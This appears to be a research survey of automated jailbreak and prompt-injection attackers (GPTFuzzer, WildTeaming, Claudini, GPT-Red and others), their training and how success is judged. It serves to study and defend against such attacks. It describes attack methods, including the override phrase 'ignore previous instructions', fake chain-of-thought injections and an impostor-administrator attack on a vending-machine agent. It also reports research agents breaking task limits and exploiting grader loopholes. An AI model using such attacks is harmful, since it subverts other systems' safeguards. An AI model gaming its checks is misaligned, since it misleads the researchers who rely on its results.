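PAIR's attacker model uses strategies its designers wrote, and GOAT's attacker model chooses from seven known techniques. A program that only reuses human ideas can still be valuable because it tries them faster than a person could, but it may miss attacks nobody has thought of. Automated attackers rely on human ideas to different degrees, from programs that edit human-written jailbreaks to coding agents that write new search algorithms. The results below are for jailbreaks unless stated otherwise.

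### Editing prompts that people wrote

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adapts fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many altered inputs and keeps the ones that cause failures. GPTFuzzer starts with 77 jailbreak templates that people wrote, each with a gap for a harmful question. It picks a template, has ChatGPT alter it, inserts a question and sends the result to the target model. If a judge model classifies the reply as a success, GPTFuzzer adds the new template to the pool and may alter it again.

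ChatGPT can write a new template in the same style, merge two templates, or change an existing one by adding text at the start, shortening it or rephrasing it. Suppose the pool for the toy chatbot that guards the word "lantern" contains a quiz-show scene and a letter from a forgetful colleague. A merged version might be a letter from a forgetful quiz-show host. Both ideas are old, but the chatbot's training may never have covered them together.

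On Llama-2-7B, all 77 original templates failed on 46 of 100 harmful questions. Yu and colleagues allowed GPTFuzzer up to 500 queries for each of these 46. It succeeded on 43 when it started from the whole pool of templates. When it started from the five best, it succeeded on all 46, with an average of about 22 queries. When it started from only the 47 templates that had never worked on this model, it still succeeded on 21 questions.

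So a variation on a prompt can succeed against a model even when the original fails. The source of the successful variations is less clear. The failed templates may have contained useful parts, or ChatGPT may have added ideas of its own. Only a run without human templates could separate the two, and Yu and colleagues left that to future work. They acknowledge that the new templates often share phrases and structures with the old ones, and that the program has difficulty finding new patterns of attack. When they allowed only one kind of alteration, merging worked best. The best merged template succeeded on 47% of the 100 questions, compared with 37% for new templates in an old style and 60% when all five alterations were available.

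*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) stays even closer to the original. Its program takes one human-written jailbreak and has a language model rewrite it into a varied set of versions. It scores each version with GCG's loss, so it needs the target's output probabilities. The program keeps the best versions unchanged, swaps sentences among the others, and sometimes has those rewritten again. It also finds words that tend to appear in high-scoring prompts and uses them to replace near-synonyms in other prompts. Staying close to a prompt that has already worked makes the search much smaller but also limits what it can find.

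### Mining tactics from real conversations

The program in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) takes tactics from people, but not whole prompts. The researchers began with two public collections of chatbot conversations and kept about 16,850 prompts that a moderation tool had flagged and that drew harmful replies from a lightly trained model. They read about 200 of these and listed the 35 tactics they found. GPT-4 then searched the full set for those 35 and any others. It found 105,438 uses of tactics, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 kinds.

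They analysed machine-written attacks in the same way and found 162 kinds of tactic in a sample of 400 PAIR prompts. The 666 jailbreak templates that people had shared online contained 510. The difference in sample size is too small to explain this gap, so people had produced a wider range of tactics than PAIR's attacker model.

To attack a target, WildTeaming picks several tactics at random and has another model use them to rewrite a harmful request. Two filters discard rewrites that drift off topic or become harmless. On GPT-4, WildTeaming succeeded about as often as PAIR (79.9% of requests for WildTeaming, 78.6% for PAIR), but it was better at finding several different attacks for the same request. The researchers measured how often each method could find one distinct attack within 30 tries, then two, and so on up to five, and averaged the five rates. On GPT-4, the average was 60.1% for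 WildTeaming and 44.9% for PAIR.

On Vicuna the scores were 88.1% and 59.5%, while AutoDAN scored 19.4%. A method that always found exactly one attack would score 20%, so AutoDAN was producing almost entirely versions of a single attack. Although it succeeded at least once on 89.3% of the requests, this is a serious weakness for a developer who wants varied examples to train on.

### Learning which tactics to combine

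Random selection wastes most of its attempts on tactics that don't suit the target. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, kept WildTeaming's materials but had a program learn which combinations work. They used about 50,500 harmful requests, which GPT-4 had written for WildTeaming, and 13,311 tactics. With one tactic per request, this gives about 672 million possible pairs. Each attempt goes as follows:

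1. The program draws 500 pairs at random.
2. It converts each request and each tactic into 10 numbers that represent its meaning, so a pair becomes a list of 20 numbers.
3. A small neural network, with only 2,201 weights, estimates each pair's chance of success (μ) and the uncertainty of that estimate (σ).
4. The program draws a random score for each pair from a normal distribution, N(μ, σ²), and selects the pair with the highest score.
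5. Mixtral writes an attack based on that pair, the target replies, and a judge model decides whether the attack worked.
6. The network learns from the result. If the attack worked, the program retires that pair so that it can't count the same success again.

The random score in step 4 keeps the program from settling on one tactic too early. In the "lantern" example, the network might estimate that asking for a poem has a 30% chance of success, with little uncertainty, and that asking for a museum label has a 20% chance, with a lot of uncertainty. The random scores might then be 31% and 38%, so the program would try the museum label. If that failed, the network would lower its estimate for museum labels and for similar tactics, such as auction catalogues, because texts with similar meanings have similar numbers.

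Over 10,000 attempts, the program scores five million pairs, which is less than 1% of the total. A setting controls how much it explores. These are the results on Llama-3-70B:

| Selection | Successful attacks | Different requests | Different tactics | Average similarity of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (WildTeaming) | 876 | 864 | 876 | 0.262 |
| Learned, more exploration | 1,552 | 1,321 | 1,414 | 0.265 |
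| Learned, less exploration | 4,500 | 1,052 | 2,933 | 0.352 |

The number of successes rose fivefold without any new tactics, but the program was also choosing the requests, so part of the gain came from finding topics that the model guarded poorly. Zymet and colleagues ran another test with fixed requests from HarmBench, where the program chose only the tactics. It succeeded on 93.4% of the requests to Llama-3-70B, with up to 150 tries at each. WildTeaming's average success rate on this model was 8.8%, and random tactics that worked at that rate on every request would also almost certainly succeed within 150 tries. The test had no random baseline, so we can't tell how much the learning helped.

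The trained network's performance on another target is better evidence. After training only on Mistral-7B, it succeeded in 25.4% of attempts on Llama-3-70B, compared with 8.8% for random selection. Evidently, the two models shared some weaknesses that the network had learned to exploit.

### Programs that build their own library

Other programs collect tactics as they run. In *AutoDAN-Turbo* (2024), an attacker model develops strategies by trial and error, and the program stores the successful ones for reuse. According to Zymet and colleagues, it can learn tactics from scratch, but such searches have found only a few dozen new ones over many trials. It got Llama-3-70B to comply with 67.2% of HarmBench requests, compared with 93.4% for their own program, which uses thousands of human tactics. The two programs differ in other ways, so the human tactics may not account for the whole gap.

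*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that reads the research literature to find attacks. One agent searches an academic database for recent papers on jailbreaking and scores them for novelty and reported success. It then proposes attacks, some copied directly from the papers and some combining their principles, and writes code for them. If an attack works on fewer than 30% of a small set of test requests, the agent revises it. A second agent chooses from a library of attacks for each new request, using a record of which combinations have worked before.

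The library began with four attacks by people. To find out what the agent's proposals added, Zhou and colleagues tested three versions of the library on Llama-3.1-70B:

| Attacks in the library | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Human attacks and the agent's proposals | 82% |
| The agent's proposals only | 78% |
| Human attacks only | 75% |

Many of the agent's "proposed" attacks, which at first appeared slightly better than the human ones, were not its own ideas. They included rewriting a request in the past tense and supplying example answers, both of which researchers had already published, as well as role-play and appeals to authority. The paper describes only two as novel. One moves the request into another language or cultural setting, and the other hides it in an encoded puzzle. Even these closely resemble earlier attacks, since other researchers had already jailbroken GPT-4 with translated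 requests, and Wei and colleagues had tested encodings in 2023.

The gap between 75% and 78% is also too small to mean much. The main experiment used 240 requests, so three percentage points would be about seven requests. The human attacks could do better than 75%. The most successful combination the program found joined two of them: a prompt by the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Prompter, and ArtPrompt, which spells out sensitive words in pictures made of text characters. When the researchers tested this pair by itself, it worked on 83% of requests. The human-only library contained both attacks, so its lower score must partly reflect how the second agent chose which attacks to use.

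Choosing well mattered a great deal. On GPT-4o, the full program had a success rate of 69%, compared with 43% without the record of past results and 12% with random choices. As with Zymet and colleagues' program, much of the benefit came from learning how to use known attacks.

### Leaving out the tactics

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives its attacker no expert-written strategies. The attacker, Gemma 3 27B, receives a simple instruction with a description of the forbidden behaviour and writes 1,000 different prompts. The program tries each prompt five times on each of two small open models, and a judge counts how many of the ten replies are harmful. Only the 30 highest-scoring prompts go to the real target, and the attack counts as successful if any of them works.

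On 200 HarmBench requests, this method succeeded 99.5% of the time on GPT-4o and 96.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attack from *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, which does use human strategies, succeeded 97.5% and 60.5% of the time, and PAIR succeeded 39.0% and 3.0% of the time. A list of tactics is therefore not essential. Hu and colleagues instead used a large number of guesses and a way of screening them that takes little compute.

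Both targets date from 2024, though, and defences have improved a good deal since then. Leaving strategies out of the instructions also doesn't remove human ideas from the attacker model. Gemma 3 came out in 2025, after people had been posting jailbreaks online for more than two years, and its training data probably included some of them. The experiment can't show whether the model came up with its tactics or learned them from its training data.

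Hu and colleagues also found that the attacker could improve by learning from its own successes. They trained it on prompts that had worked in nine categories of harm, then tested it on five others for which it had seen no successful attacks. Success rates rose two- to fourfold in both groups, so it had learned more than how to attack particular topics. Training also made it more repetitive. Across all 14 categories, its average success rate on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 21.1% to 56.2%, but the number of distinct topics in a sample of 1,000 successful prompts fell from 196 to 182. When the researchers removed near-duplicates from the training examples, it covered 346 topics and still succeeded 52.5% of the time.

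### Coding agents that write search algorithms

*Claudini* (2026) tests a different kind of invention, in which an AI agent writes programs like GCG that search for adversarial suffixes, instead of writing jailbreaks itself. The agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, starts with the code and results of 33 published methods. It proposes a new method, writes the code, runs it and reads the resulting loss before trying again. Every method gets the same suffix length and the same amount of computation, so none can win just by running longer.

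The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that sorts messages into safe and unsafe. The suffix had to make it skip its reasoning and declare a harmful request safe. The paper calls this a jailbreak, but a success only gets the request past the filter, and a chatbot behind the filter could still refuse. The agent developed its methods on one harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others:

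| Method | Loss on the development request | Loss on new requests | Success on new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| Agent's best, first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
| Agent's best, second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

The earlier method, a GCG variant called I-GCG (not the I-GCG that Jia and colleagues introduced), did better on the development request and much worse on the new ones. The researchers picked the agent's best version in each run by its success on the same 40 requests, which probably overstates how well it works. But they also picked the best of 33 earlier methods, and a difference of 13 requests out of 40 is too large to dismiss.

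The second task involved no harmful content. Each method had to find a suffix that made a model produce ten randomly chosen tokens, so only the quality of the search mattered. As a control, the researchers used a standard tuning program to adjust the settings of 25 earlier methods, with 100 trials for each. The agent's sixth method beat the best of these, so the agent was doing more than adjusting settings.

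The researchers then started the agent with only GCG, and its best loss on Qwen2.5-7B was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had all 33 methods. For another agent, GPT-5.5, the loss rose from 1.06 to 6.03. This test doesn't show what the agents could do from scratch, because they still had internet access. Claude found one of the missing methods online and downloaded a small model to run it.

*Claudini* also traces where the improvements came from. Most came from combining published methods and then adjusting the settings at length. The best method on random tokens combined two techniques, one that starts with blends of tokens and gradually settles on single ones, and one that rescales the gradient. The agent then tried 46 versions with different settings. The paper finds new ideas mainly in how its agents got stalled searches moving again, for example by changing some tokens at random. But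 one of these ideas, iterated local search, is a standard technique, for which the paper cites a 2003 handbook.

The combinations also worked outside the task they were developed on. In a prompt-injection test on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks, the injected text had to make the model answer "Hacked" instead of following a harmless instruction. The best agent-written methods, which had been developed on random tokens and other models, succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best of the tuned earlier methods. On random tokens, however, the method with the lowest loss on Qwen2.5-7B had a slightly higher loss than plain GCG on Llama-2-7B (4.49 against 4.15).

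Some of the agents' more original moves were ways of cheating. After about 95 versions in the first safeguard run, Claude began to lengthen the suffix beyond the limit and start each search from the previous best result. This lowered the loss on the development request but didn't help on new ones. GPT-5.5 noticed that the ten target tokens would fit in the suffix, so it could start the search with them already in the prompt. The researchers told it to stop, because this gave a very low loss without improving the search method.

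### Recombination and invention

None of these programs has clearly produced a kind of attack that people hadn't already described. This is only limited evidence that they can't invent one, because the experiments measured whether attacks succeeded, not whether they were new. To call an attack new, somebody has to compare it with everything published before, and the labels in *AutoRedTeamer* and *Claudini* show how easily a known idea can be mistaken for a new one.

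Programs do worse without a library, but a human researcher without access to earlier work presumably would too, since most of the 33 methods in *Claudini* derive from GCG. The researchers suspect that their set-up also held the agents back, because each experiment had to be a complete attack run, whereas a person could look into a half-formed idea and see why it failed. They regard their results as a lower limit on what agents can do.

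Recombining existing tactics already produces more attacks than a developer can block one by one. WildTeaming's requests and tactics allow over eight trillion combinations with just two tactics per request. Attacks that share no parts with earlier ones would be even harder to prepare for. The best candidates for such attacks so far are the novel prompt injections that OpenAI reports from GPT-Red.

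## What does training an attacker add to prompting one?

A prompted attacker such as PAIR's starts every run with the same weights, so it loses whatever it learned about a target when the run ends. Reinforcement learning changes the attacker's weights after each batch of attempts, making prompts like the successful ones more probable. The attacker can then apply what it has learned to new requests. But training also tends to make it produce similar prompts, which is a serious fault when the goal is to find many different weaknesses.

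### The basic method

Perez, Huang and colleagues trained an attacker this way in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), before ChatGPT came out. The attacker was Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, and the target was Gopher prompted to act as a chatbot. The attacker had to write opening questions that would draw an offensive reply. The chatbot had no refusal training, so the attacker's questions weren't jailbreaks in the strict sense, but later work on jailbreaks builds on the same method.

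In the language of reinforcement learning, the attacker is a policy, π, which gives a probability to every possible prompt x. The target replies with y, and a judge (here a classifier trained to recognise offensive text) gives the reply a score, R(y), which serves as the reward. The usual objective is:

max_π E[R(y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref), where D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(x) / π_ref(x))]

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty, with strength β, for drifting from π_ref, the language model the attacker started as. The penalty keeps the prompts close to natural text, and Perez and colleagues also included it to stop the attacker from converging on a single prompt.

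Without reinforcement learning, Gopher wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. After training with the weakest penalty the researchers tried, the rate was over 40%. But 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because training had favored asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible, which often drew offensive replies. With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as varied and effective as those that paid human testers had written for an earlier study.

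### Why one trick takes over

Take the toy chatbot that guards the word "lantern". Suppose the untrained attacker asks for the word plainly 90% of the time, which never works. It asks for a poem 5% of the time, which works 60% of the time, and for a museum label 5% of the time, which works 50% of the time. With no penalty, the best policy is to ask for a poem every time, although a developer would want to know about the museum label too. With the penalty, the best policy is:

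π*(x) ∝ π_ref(x) · exp(R̄(x) / β)

where R̄(x) is the average reward for prompt x. For three values of β, this gives:

| β | Plain request | Poem | Museum label | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 71% | 26% | 56% |
| 0.02 | 0% | 99% | 1% | 60% |

With a strong penalty, the attacker keeps using both tricks but also keeps making useless plain requests. With a weak penalty, it uses mostly the poem. Even at the middle setting, it uses the poem nearly three times as often as the other trick, although the poem succeeds only slightly more often (60% against 50%).

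Real training can do worse than this formula, because the attacker learns only from prompts it has tried. Once most of its attempts are poems, it rarely finds other kinds of prompt that work. When *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) removed the reward for variety from training, one attacker ended up repeating little more than the words "would" and "you".

A developer who tracks only an attacker's success rate can miss its loss of variety. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker with 14 billion parameters to jailbreak a small Microsoft model that was learning to resist at the same time. After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. Tava measured how much the attacks on each request differed in meaning, and divided the result by the untrained attacker's figure. In two of the three runs, this ratio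 first rose, to 1.41 and 1.66. By the end of training, it was between 0.61 and 0.63 in all three, a loss of more than a third of the untrained attacker's variety. Over the same period, the attacker's success rate against a fixed copy of the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

### A reward for novelty

One remedy is to pay the attacker for trying something new. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, added two kinds of term to the objective:

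max_π E[ R(y) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ_E log π(x) + Σᵢ λᵢ Bᵢ(x) ]

The λ_E term is an entropy bonus, which is larger for prompts the attacker was unlikely to write. Each Bᵢ is a novelty reward, which compares the prompt with all those the attacker has written during training. One of these rewards counts shared sequences of words, and another compares meanings.

Novelty rewards depend on which prompts the attacker has already tried, unlike the entropy bonus. An attacker that kept picking at random from the same ten prompts would still get some entropy bonus, but the novelty reward for each prompt would shrink as it was repeated. In the "lantern" example, poems would still work 60% of the time, but after a hundred of them, a museum label would get a higher total reward than another poem.

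Hong and colleagues used a very small attacker, a 137-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Against older models with little or no safety training, it was at least as successful as an attacker trained in the ordinary way, and its prompts were more varied. Neither a stronger drift penalty nor more random sampling matched it on both success and variety.

They then attacked the safety-trained version of Llama-2-7B and found 196 prompts whose replies a classifier labelled toxic. The published examples are not convincing. One prompt asked about the best time the model had ever had playing college football, and Llama replied that college football isn't a real activity. The classifier gave this reply a 51% chance of being toxic. It gave 94% to a reply explaining that a language model can't become a doctor. Both replies are odd, but neither is toxic. A novelty reward gives as much credit for a new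 way to trigger a false positive as for a new way to elicit toxic text, so it can fill the results with the classifier's errors.

### Choosing goals separately from attacks

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) first use a language model to produce thousands of specific goals, each with a question for grading the target's reply. In their prompt-injection tests, for example, one harmless goal was to make the target recommend daily exercise, and the grading question was whether the reply urged daily exercise. They then train a single attacker to achieve whichever goal it receives. Because the goals differ, the attacker can't earn its reward by drawing out the same reply each time.

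It could still use the same style each time, for example by asking for a quiz-show scene whatever the secret word was. Beutel and colleagues therefore had the attacker write five attacks in a row for each goal, and rewarded each new one for differing from those before it. To compare styles and not topics, they took the embedding φ(p) of each attack, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and removed the part that the goals' own embeddings could account for:

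φ_style(p) = φ(p) − φ(p)P

R_div = 1 − max_t sim(φ_style(p_t), φ_style(p_T))

P is a matrix that picks out the part related to the goals, p_T is the new attack, and each p_t is an earlier one. The attacker's total reward is its success score multiplied by the diversity score and a few other scores, including one that rewards short attacks. Because the scores are multiplied, an unusual attack earns little if it fails.

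These are the jailbreak results on GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over ten attacks per goal. Higher diversity scores mean more variety:

| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty reward (Hong and colleagues) | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, one attack at a time | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
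| Separate goals, five attacks, style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Training turned an attacker that almost never succeeded into one that usually did, and the split recovered part of the lost variety. But success here means that a moderation classifier flagged the reply, and the attackers had mostly learned to elicit any reply it would flag. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the reply met the goal the attacker had been given, the rate was 15% for the attacker trained on one attack at a time and only 3% for those trained on five.

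The prompt-injection results are better evidence that training helped, because the reward in those experiments depended only on the assigned goal. The prompted attacker succeeded 2% of the time and the full method 35%. Results varied considerably between runs, and Beutel and colleagues warned that an attacker might still find weaknesses in the grader instead of the target.

### Newer remedies

A jailbreak prompt's topic can easily obscure its strategy, so a diversity score that doesn't account for topic mostly measures topic. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity of jailbreak prompts on a scale where 1 means identical. With one standard embedding model, pairs that made the same request using different strategies averaged 0.65, while pairs that made different requests using the same strategy averaged 0.35.

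Song and colleagues also remove the topic before comparing prompts, and they reward variety only in attacks that already work well enough. They add a reward for strategies that are rare among the other attacks on the same request. Their attacker, which was trained only against Llama 3.1 8B, writes a whole multi-turn jailbreak in advance. With ten tries at each request, it succeeded on 98.8% of requests to that model and 71.0% of requests to Claude Opus 4.6. On Llama, its diversity score was 2.1 times that of the existing attacker with the closest success rate.

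*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) uses a GFlowNet, a training method that tries to make the probability of each prompt proportional to its reward instead of maximising reward. In the "lantern" example, poems would get about 55% of the attempts and museum labels about 45%. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) point out that this training is known to be unstable and can also collapse, especially when the judge's scores are noisy, and they propose a version that learns by comparing pairs of prompts.

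None of these rewards is safe to add without testing. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a diversity term helped in one set-up, but adding it to the best settings reduced the attacker's success rate to almost zero.

### When every attempt fails

Reinforcement learning also has trouble getting started against a well-defended target. Tava, Song and colleagues and many others use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the attacker writes a group of prompts for the same request and the program scores each one relative to the group:

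Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for prompt i, and Aᵢ determines how strongly training pushes the attacker towards or away from that prompt. If one prompt in a group of 16 succeeds, Aᵢ is 3.9 for that prompt and −0.26 for each of the others. If all 16 fail, Aᵢ is zero for every prompt and the attacker learns nothing from the group.

Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, deal with this by starting with an easier target. They train a copy of the target to answer harmful requests, and record the resulting change in its weights, ΔW. They can then make targets of any difficulty in between:

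W = W₀ + α · ΔW

The target rarely refuses at α = 1 and is the original model at α = 0. The attacker starts at α = 1. Whenever the average score of its latest group reaches 60 out of 100, the program lowers α by 0.2, which gives six versions of the target.

The researchers first trained a separate attacker for each of several requests about dangerous chemicals, explosives and drugs, choosing requests on which thousands of earlier attempts had failed. They tried four requests on each of three targets: gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 4 31B with reasoning, and Gemma 4 31B without reasoning. The curriculum had the highest average success rate in all 12 cases. On gpt-oss-120b, between 26% and 61% of its prompts worked. On Gemma, the rate ranged from under 1% to 50%, and some runs found no working prompts. Training directly against the original target worked in only one of the 12 cases.

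They also compared the curriculum with an earlier method called the propensity bound. This takes answers from the easier copy and adjusts the reward according to how likely the original target would have been to give them. It succeeded clearly in only one of the 12 cases. But it came out ahead when a single attacker trained on eight requests at once. These are the success rates on 39 requests that the attackers hadn't seen in training, in per cent:

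| Target | Direct training | Curriculum | Propensity bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (no reasoning) | 7.0 | 44.2 | 60.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56.4 | 54.3 | 62.8 |

Direct training did well on gpt-oss-120b this time, probably because some of the eight requests were easy enough for the attacker to start learning. A curriculum of models therefore seems most useful for a single, very difficult request.

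The steps between targets have to be small. With only three versions of the target, all three test runs reached the original model and then failed against it. Without the drift penalty, two of three runs ended up with an attacker that wrote nearly the same prompt every time. The method makes it easier to find an attack but does little to produce varied ones. Even in successful runs, separately trained attackers often used the same strategy of giving the target an expert or teaching role.

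The method requires the target's weights, though a training run on one request cost only about $50. The success rates also depend on the judge, which was gpt-oss-120b itself. Other judge models agreed with its verdicts 78% to 90% of the time and tended to score gpt-oss-120b's answers lower than it did.

### GPT-Red's threat model and its query tool

The largest published attempt to train an attacker is GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5 and trained it with roughly as much computation as OpenAI used for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models. Most of the work concerned prompt injection.

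In the indirect injection tasks, GPT-Red can change a single tool response or a few unimportant files that the defender will read. In the earlier bookshop example, it could rewrite one product review but not the shop's instructions to its assistant. It usually sees the user's latest message and the text it will replace. Its goals include making the defender leak simulated private data, run untrusted code or delete a directory.

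GPT-Red writes its draft attacks to files and tests them with a tool that inserts a draft into the task, runs the defender and returns the results. These can include the defender's actions, its token probabilities and comments from judge models. GPT-Red also has a terminal, so it can write code that generates or combines attacks. In one direct injection task, it identified a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers.

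To test whether this feedback was useful, the researchers gave an untrained attacker model the same number of queries either as independent attempts or as a sequence in which it could learn from each result. The sequential attempts succeeded more often on direct injections, and their advantage grew with the number of queries. In PAIR, by contrast, later revisions added less and less. The newer attacker is more capable and receives more detailed feedback, either of which could explain the difference.

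### Seven steps of self-play

GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which the attacker and a group of defenders train at the same time. Each round has seven steps:

1. The program picks a task, with its conversation and files, and a defender.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in the result of a tool call, and gives GPT-Red a goal.
3. GPT-Red tests drafts on the defender and submits a final attack. The program discards the test runs.
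4. The program checks that the attack is valid, and gives a reward of zero if it isn't.
5. It inserts the attack, and the defender continues the task from that point.
6. It rewards GPT-Red for achieving its goal, and the defender for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
7. It updates the weights of both models.

The validity check in step 4 combines fixed rules with judgements by language models. For instance, it can reject an attack that is too long or isn't formatted like a real tool response. Without this check, GPT-Red could win by changing things that a real attacker couldn't reach.

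Attackers still found loopholes in the scoring. In one direct injection task, the system prompt banned emojis, Unicode symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the grading code counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploited ambiguous cases like this.

### Many defenders

When the researchers trained an attacker against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. They switched to many defenders, including some that were highly resistant to different types of attack, so that no single trick would work on all of them. In one early run, GPT-Red trained against nine fixed defenders, and many of the attacks it found for one defender didn't transfer to the other eight. It had evidently learned to look for weaknesses specific to each model.

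In a smaller experiment on direct injections, Wallace and colleagues took an attacker that had trained against an improving defender and tested saved versions of each against the other. Later attackers did better against nearly every version of the defender, including the earliest, which suggests that the attacker didn't forget how to beat older defenders as it trained. Attackers that trained against a defender that wasn't learning did well mainly against that defender, and were more likely to repeat themselves.

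### What the training added

Because GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, comparing the two gives a fairly direct measure of what training added. Both used the same tools to attack a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini in ten data-theft scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't trained on. They made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones. Some of the gap may come from GPT-5.5's safety training, which could inhibit its attacks. GPT-Red also found working injections in more scenarios than human testers had.

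The trained attacker's methods became more elaborate as training went on. Early attacks simply told the defender to ignore its previous instructions. Later ones included a "fake chain of thought", text written to look like the defender's own reasoning, which the defender then acted on. Wallace and colleagues report success rates reaching 95% or more for these attacks against GPT-5.1. They say the technique was new when they found it, though other researchers discovered it independently at about the same time.

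GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation first, then got the live agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator in its message.

### Training on refusal jailbreaks

GPT-Red's training also included jailbreaks, with their own reward. GPT-Red tries to steer a conversation, in one message or several, towards something the defender should refuse. A judge scores how close the defender's reply comes to the most harmful answer possible. GPT-Red learns to raise this score, while the defender learns to lower it by refusing or giving a safe answer.

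Two filters stop GPT-Red from earning this reward too easily. One rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for it in another form. With the toy chatbot, for example, a prompt that asked for "lantern" in French would get a reply containing the secret, but the user would learn nothing new. The other rejects prompts that don't look like something a real user might write.

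Wallace and colleagues keep GPT-Red inside OpenAI and separate from the models it releases, so that its skills don't reach real attackers. As a result, outside researchers can't repeat the tests. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn attacks and content-policy jailbreaks, and they plan to expand that training. The published tests comparing it with other attackers all involve prompt injection.

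## What counts as a successful jailbreak, and can success rates be compared?

Whether a jailbreak counts as successful can depend on what the evaluator is measuring. Suppose an attacker uses a jailbreak prompt to ask the toy model that guards the ending of a detective novel who the murderer is. The model complies but names the butler when the murderer was the doctor, so its answer is useless. A developer checking whether refusal training holds would count this as a successful attack, but someone estimating how much harm the model could do would not.

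Researchers have used different standards for a successful jailbreak. In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues count any clear attempt by the model to do what the harmful request asks, even if it produces code with errors, because they wanted to measure a model's safeguards separately from its ability. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) instead judge an answer by how much it would help the attacker.

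### How judges go wrong

The simplest judge searches the response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Mazeika and colleagues tested this method and several others on three kinds of odd response: ones that begin with a refusal and then comply, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful answers to some other request. A good judge should accept only the responses that comply after refusing. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, and the last column gives agreement with people on about 600 responses to real attacks:

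| Judge | Refuses, then complies | Random harmless text | Answers another request | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 45.2 | 28.2 | 35.2 | 69.9 |
| GPTFuzzer's classifier | 68.9 | 96.3 | 35.2 | 75.4 |
| Llama Guard (a safety classifier) | 50.8 | 99.0 | 72.8 | 66.9 |
| GPT-4 with PAIR's instructions | 89.0 | 100.0 | 78.7 | 88.4 |
| HarmBench's classifier | 95.7 | 98.0 | 93.4 | 93.2 |

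Phrase matching wrongly counted over 70% of the random harmless paragraphs as jailbreaks. GPTFuzzer's classifier labelled harmless text correctly but counted most of the harmful answers to the wrong request as jailbreaks. HarmBench's classifier, a Llama 2 model trained to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts, did best overall, though its makers also designed the tests. Phrase matching was also sensitive to response length, and changing how many tokens the target model wrote could change the success rate by up to 30%.

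A language model can also judge by a rubric. StrongREJECT asks one whether the response refuses, and then for marks from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. It converts the marks to a scale from 0 to 1 and computes:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

If the toy model's answer is only that the murderer was "someone in the house", the judge might give it 2 for specific and 4 for convincing. These become 0.25 and 0.75, which average to a score of 0.5. Phrase matching would give the same answer full marks.

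Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 responses and compared their median ratings with the scores from nine automatic judges. On average, phrase matching scored responses 0.48 too high and PAIR's judge 0.15 too high, while StrongREJECT and HarmBench's classifier were within about 0.01. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, phrase matching's ranking of attacks had a correlation of −0.39 with people's ranking, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT's.

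Even the better judges have trouble with responses that look like successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports attacks on four open models using HarmBench requests. People labelled 6,642 responses that a version of StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, and found only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). Four other judges, given an equal mix of harmful and harmless responses from this set, did only slightly better than guessing on average. On responses to plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for one target model and 58% for another.

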